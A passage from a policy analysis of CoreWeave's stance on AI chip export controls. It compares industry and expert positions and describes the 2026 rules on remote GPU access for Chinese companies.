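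CoreWeave could have avoided the national cap by getting universal validated end user status, which would have let it put up to 7 percent of its total computing power in India. The rule measured chip performance, but megawatts give a rough idea of the effect. For 240 megawatts to be 7 percent of its fleet, CoreWeave would need about 3.4 gigawatts. It had 1.5 gigawatts running in June 2026 and 3.7 under contract, so the project would fit only after the company had built most of its contracted capacity. If it doubled the Indian site, it would need almost 6.9 gigawatts. If the rule had survived with the same percentages, CoreWeave would probably have had to build in India more slowly or give up the option to double.

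The company also depends heavily on Nvidia. According to Futuriom's *CoreWeave IPO Filing Offers a Glimpse Inside* (2025), all 250,000 GPUs that CoreWeave had when it applied to sell shares to the public came from Nvidia. Nvidia also owned close to 13 percent of CoreWeave in August 2026, according to Fortune. CoreWeave therefore has a reason not to publicly oppose its main supplier on a question as important to Nvidia as sales to China. This might explain why Intrator has avoided the subject, but this is an inference, and he may have had no occasion to discuss it.

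CoreWeave's interests on China probably differ from Nvidia's. Nvidia earns money on a chip whoever buys it. CoreWeave buys chips to rent out, so while they are scarce, every GPU that goes to a Chinese company is one that CoreWeave and its competitors cannot have. Controls that kept Nvidia's best chips out of China would leave more for American cloud companies and might lower the price they pay. CoreWeave would benefit less if the extra supply also pushed down rents, since it profits from high rents on the chips it already owns. But it would probably still benefit overall, because it has billions of dollars of new equipment left to buy.

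Remote access could give CoreWeave a different reason to favor chip export controls, because Chinese companies that cannot import chips but may still rent them abroad become potential customers for cloud companies. Nothing in CoreWeave's statement or Intrator's testimony suggests that it rents chips to Chinese companies, and it has little need to because it is largely sold out. Still, CoreWeave's business interests alone would probably lead it to favor strict limits on selling chips to China, loose limits on building data centers in countries like India, and few limits on whom it may rent to. Intrator has publicly argued only for the freedom to compete in foreign markets, and only in general terms.

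## How his position compares with others in the debate over diffusion rules

A government that controls AI chips has to decide who may buy them, how many, under what safeguards, and whether any may go to China. Intrator has said roughly who should be able to buy them but very little about the other questions. The other witnesses at the 2025 hearing shared his aim of spreading American technology, but only Brad Smith of Microsoft named the part of the diffusion rule he would delete. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defended the rule and proposed changes to it. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, argued for stricter controls on China in *AI and the American Dream*, his 2026 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee.

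| | Who may buy | How many chips | Safeguards | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrator | Allies and like-minded countries | No figure | "Security and technology frameworks" | Some limits, unspecified |
| Smith, Microsoft | Tier-two countries as well as allies | No national caps | Security standards for data centers | No diversion or improper access |
| Altman, OpenAI | As much of the world as possible | No figure | Train the most important models at home | Some restrictions, unspecified |
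| Su, AMD | Allies "in the very broadest sense" | No figure | Simple, enforceable rules | Some restrictions, unspecified |
| Nvidia | Nearly everyone | No national caps | Little beyond existing law | Yes |
| Anthropic | Allies, and tier-two countries within limits | Caps, higher for secure countries | Agreements between governments, more enforcement | No |
| Feith | Allies and trusted partners | No figure | Chip security, controls on renting | No advanced chips |

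### What the other companies wanted

Smith wanted to keep the security requirements that the Commerce Department had drafted and drop the limits on quantity. In Lima-Strong's transcript, he says 120 nations learned from the caps that they "couldn't necessarily count on us". He argued that a government that treats AI as critical infrastructure will not rely on a supplier that may be unable to deliver later. Intrator's argument about rivals filling a vacuum leaves out this step. A country might turn to another supplier long before reaching its cap because it expected to reach it one day. Microsoft had a stake in the outcome, with 872 permit applications pending in more than 40 countries when Smith last checked.

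Lisa Su of AMD asked for rules that were "simple, easy to follow, easy to enforce". She expected wider adoption to bring in more developers, who would improve the technology and attract still more users. But simple rules are hard to combine with the broad access she wanted. An official has to examine a Malaysian cloud company's owners, customers and perhaps its buildings to tell whether it is a front for a Chinese one. Counting chips is much simpler, which is one attraction of the caps that Smith wanted to remove.

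Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted American companies to train their most important models in the United States and run them all over the world. Separating training from use in this way would ease the tension in Intrator's position between building at home and exporting. But the same chips can do both, so somebody has to check what a foreign data center is doing. The diffusion rule already made a similar distinction when it restricted whose large models validated cloud companies could help train.

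Nvidia went furthest in criticizing the controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Taipei in May 2025 that the controls on China had failed. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 percent to 50 percent and that Chinese companies had put more effort into their own chips. On this view, American companies should keep selling to Chinese developers so that those developers keep writing software for American chips. Intrator uses the same reasoning about countries like Malaysia but has not publicly extended it to China, so his stated position is closer to Smith's than to Nvidia's.

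### The case for tighter controls

Feith agrees with Intrator that compute will probably decide the contest, and for that reason wants to keep it from China. He cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that in 2026 the United States would produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. Even if Huawei exported everything it made, it could replace little more than 2 percent of American production. This badly weakens the warning about a vacuum, at least for the next few years.

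The industry's best reply is that even a few foreign data centers with Huawei chips would give programmers a reason to support those chips, and the income would help Huawei improve the next generation. Feith answers that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and other industries without comparable American export controls, so selling it chips would not end its drive for self-reliance. His examples show that China can build an industry without being cut off first, but cutting it off could still affect how hard it tries.

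To address the longer-term danger, Feith would restrict the machines that make chips, an issue he thinks may be the most important of all. American controls on these machines work poorly while Dutch and Japanese companies keep selling China equipment, parts and servicing. Intrator's call for coordination with allies applies better to this problem than to the caps on tier two, because a few allied countries control the supply.

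Anthropic's April 2025 submission defended the diffusion rule. The company wanted to let tier-two countries with secure data centers obtain more chips through agreements with Washington. It also wanted to lower the limit of about 1,700 H100s that a tier-two buyer could order without a license, because those orders were not reviewed and could enable smuggling. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it too had a commercial interest in its proposal.

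Smith and Anthropic were closer than their views of the rule suggest, since both would have given more chips to data centers that met security standards. Smith's best objection is that Anthropic would still make a foreign company wait for its government to reach an agreement with Washington, and a company that needs chips this year may not wait. Feith did not ask Congress to bring the caps back. He said the Trump administration had stopped enforcing the diffusion rule "for some good reasons", and he supported a bill that would speed up exports to trusted partners. He and Intrator might agree on much about sales to friendly countries.

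Smuggling is Feith's strongest evidence that the safeguards matter. He cites an Epoch AI analysis, which estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, about 660,000, would be a third of China's total compute and more than two and a half times the number of GPUs CoreWeave was running at the end of 2024. The range is wide because smuggling is hard to measure, but even the low end is larger than CoreWeave's fleet was then.

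In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. Senator Cantwell had used Malaysia as an example of a country that Americans could sell to if it certified that no chips would leak. The case shows why such a certificate needs to be backed by inspections, though it does not prove that the sales are a mistake.

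The industry can reply that smuggling is already illegal, that a cap on every tier-two country punishes honest buyers for what smugglers do, and that tracking the chips would work better. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills Feith supports, would require chipmakers to build in technical measures against diversion. This reply has merit, but unlike tracking, a cap limits the damage when enforcement fails. The median estimate of smuggled chips equals the combined basic caps of about 13 tier-two countries.

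### Eighteen months without a replacement

The companies at the hearing welcomed the end of the diffusion rule, but none of them mentioned a side effect of its suspension. According to Feith, the Biden administration had folded its earlier restrictions on sales to Chinese companies abroad into the rule, so when the Trump administration stopped enforcing it in May 2025, Chinese subsidiaries in places like Malaysia and Singapore could apparently buy Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated that such sales needed a license.

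The administration changed its policy on chip sales to China more than once. It blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and allowed it in July. In December it approved sales of the more powerful H200. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review.

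The conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026) were fairly strict. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the seller shipped for use in the United States. An independent laboratory had to test every shipment, and the recipient had to screen out unauthorized remote users. Exporters also had to show that production for American users would not suffer, a condition that protects American buyers such as CoreWeave.

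Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes disagreement among people in industry, the administration and Congress over whether these conditions were too weak or made sales practically impossible. By April 2026 China had not received any H200s. Feith thought Beijing might be as responsible for this as Washington, since some Chinese officials may want their developers to rely on Huawei. If he is right, permission to sell is not enough for Nvidia to keep Chinese developers on its chips.

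The White House also adopted the industry's goal of exporting widely. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a program to promote the American AI "stack" abroad. Groups of companies would propose packages that combined chips and data centers with American models and applications, and the government would choose which to support. The program helped companies sell abroad, but they still did not know which rules would replace the diffusion rule. CoreWeave had asked the Senate for stable policy above almost everything else, but the old rule was gone and for 18 months nothing replaced it.

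### The new rule on renting chips

Chinese companies could use restricted chips without smuggling them. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, explains that American controls therefore did not stop a data center from renting chips to customers who could not import them.

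Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that by August 2026 BIS was studying how Chinese developers legally used the chips remotely. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.

The industry's best defense of renting out chips is that the owner keeps them. An American cloud company can watch for suspicious use and cut off a customer, which Nvidia cannot do with a chip it has sold. But a customer that has finished training a model can take the weights and still have them after being cut off.

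The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, made the issue urgent. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed supplied Chinese companies with computing power from Southeast Asian data centers and that officials suspected it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. On November 16 the administration released a rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. The House had already passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, and senators were considering bills on chip tracking and on licenses for sales to China.

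Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a license when a seller knows its chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country such as China. Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, or 0.3 percent of the GPUs CoreWeave had at the end of 2024.

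The rule adds up the computing power of data centers that work as a single network, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work among several sites. If eight linked sites each provided 100 H100s to Chinese companies, the total of 800 would exceed the threshold. The rule also applies when an owner buys chips for another purpose and later starts serving Chinese companies with them. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or risk future export restrictions. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt.

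Sellers also need licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that companies based in the United States are exempt if the government receives monthly reports. This suits CoreWeave, because an American company can build in Malaysia without a license while a Malaysian competitor must wait for one. India is not among the five countries, so the requirement does not affect CoreWeave's planned data center there. The same rule formally abolished most of the diffusion rule, including the caps and the control on model weights.

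The new rule is much closer than the diffusion rule to what Intrator asked for. It restricts service to companies from named countries and doesn't cap anyone else's purchases. It does less to address his complaint about participation, because the administration again put a rule into effect before considering public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

Remote access concerns CoreWeave more directly than Nvidia or AMD because remote access is all CoreWeave sells. CoreWeave has to know who owns its customers, and probably also whom they serve, since the rule covers computing power provided "to or for" the restricted companies. The rule's reach into CoreWeave's American data centers is less clear. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and selling a chip to a data center in Texas does not obviously count as any of these. Feith had warned that Chinese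 companies could rent chips even in Ashburn, Virginia.

In practice, chip sellers may settle the matter before lawyers do. Even before the rule, Nvidia had required overseas cloud partners to get 51 percent of their business from non-Chinese customers, according to Downing (2026) in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. By late November, sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to supply "neoclouds" (specialized GPU cloud companies such as CoreWeave) that rented any capacity to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited by Stan (2026) in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. For a company that gets its GPUs from Nvidia, the effective limit on such rentals would then be zero instead of 760 H100s.

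CoreWeave does not appear to have responded publicly to the rule. It has little reason to oppose the rule while its other customers want more chips than it has. It might be hurt indirectly if overseas competitors turned away their Chinese tenants and offered the idle machines to CoreWeave's customers at lower prices.

### Chinese models on American chips

The new rule concerns Chinese customers and does not address the spread of Chinese models. In a November 2026 Fortune article, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Hanna Dohmen and Sam Bresnick describe how American data centers help these models spread. A Chinese developer publishes a model's weights. Another company, often an American one, then rents GPUs, runs the model and sells access to users around the world. At least 16 such providers based outside China, including Amazon,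 offered DeepSeek's latest model.

This challenges an assumption Intrator shares with the other witnesses, that exporting American infrastructure also spreads American AI. Senator Andy Kim asked Altman whether countries that build on American infrastructure become more likely to use American applications. Altman said it "probably does make it marginally more likely", which is a modest claim for a policy meant to win the world over to American technology. The 16 providers suggest why he was right to be modest, since a GPU runs a Chinese model as readily as an American one and earns its owner the same rent.

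Bresnick and his co-authors say that such use increases China's influence and brings its developers revenue. The point about influence seems stronger, because a developer that publishes its weights under a permissive license may earn nothing when others run them. The article also allows a defense of Intrator. China cannot make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone foreign ones, so many of these users would otherwise have less access to AI of any kind. When they run DeepSeek on American chips, American companies still earn money from the hardware, and Washington keeps some control over where it goes.

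So Intrator's argument for exports is stronger if the aim is to sell American computing power than if it is to have the world use American models. The government's export program packages American models with the chips to serve both aims, but a buyer can install another model later. To prevent that, Washington would have to tell cloud companies which published models their customers may run. For CoreWeave, which rents out machines and lets customers choose their models, that would be much more intrusive than having to get a license to serve Chinese companies.
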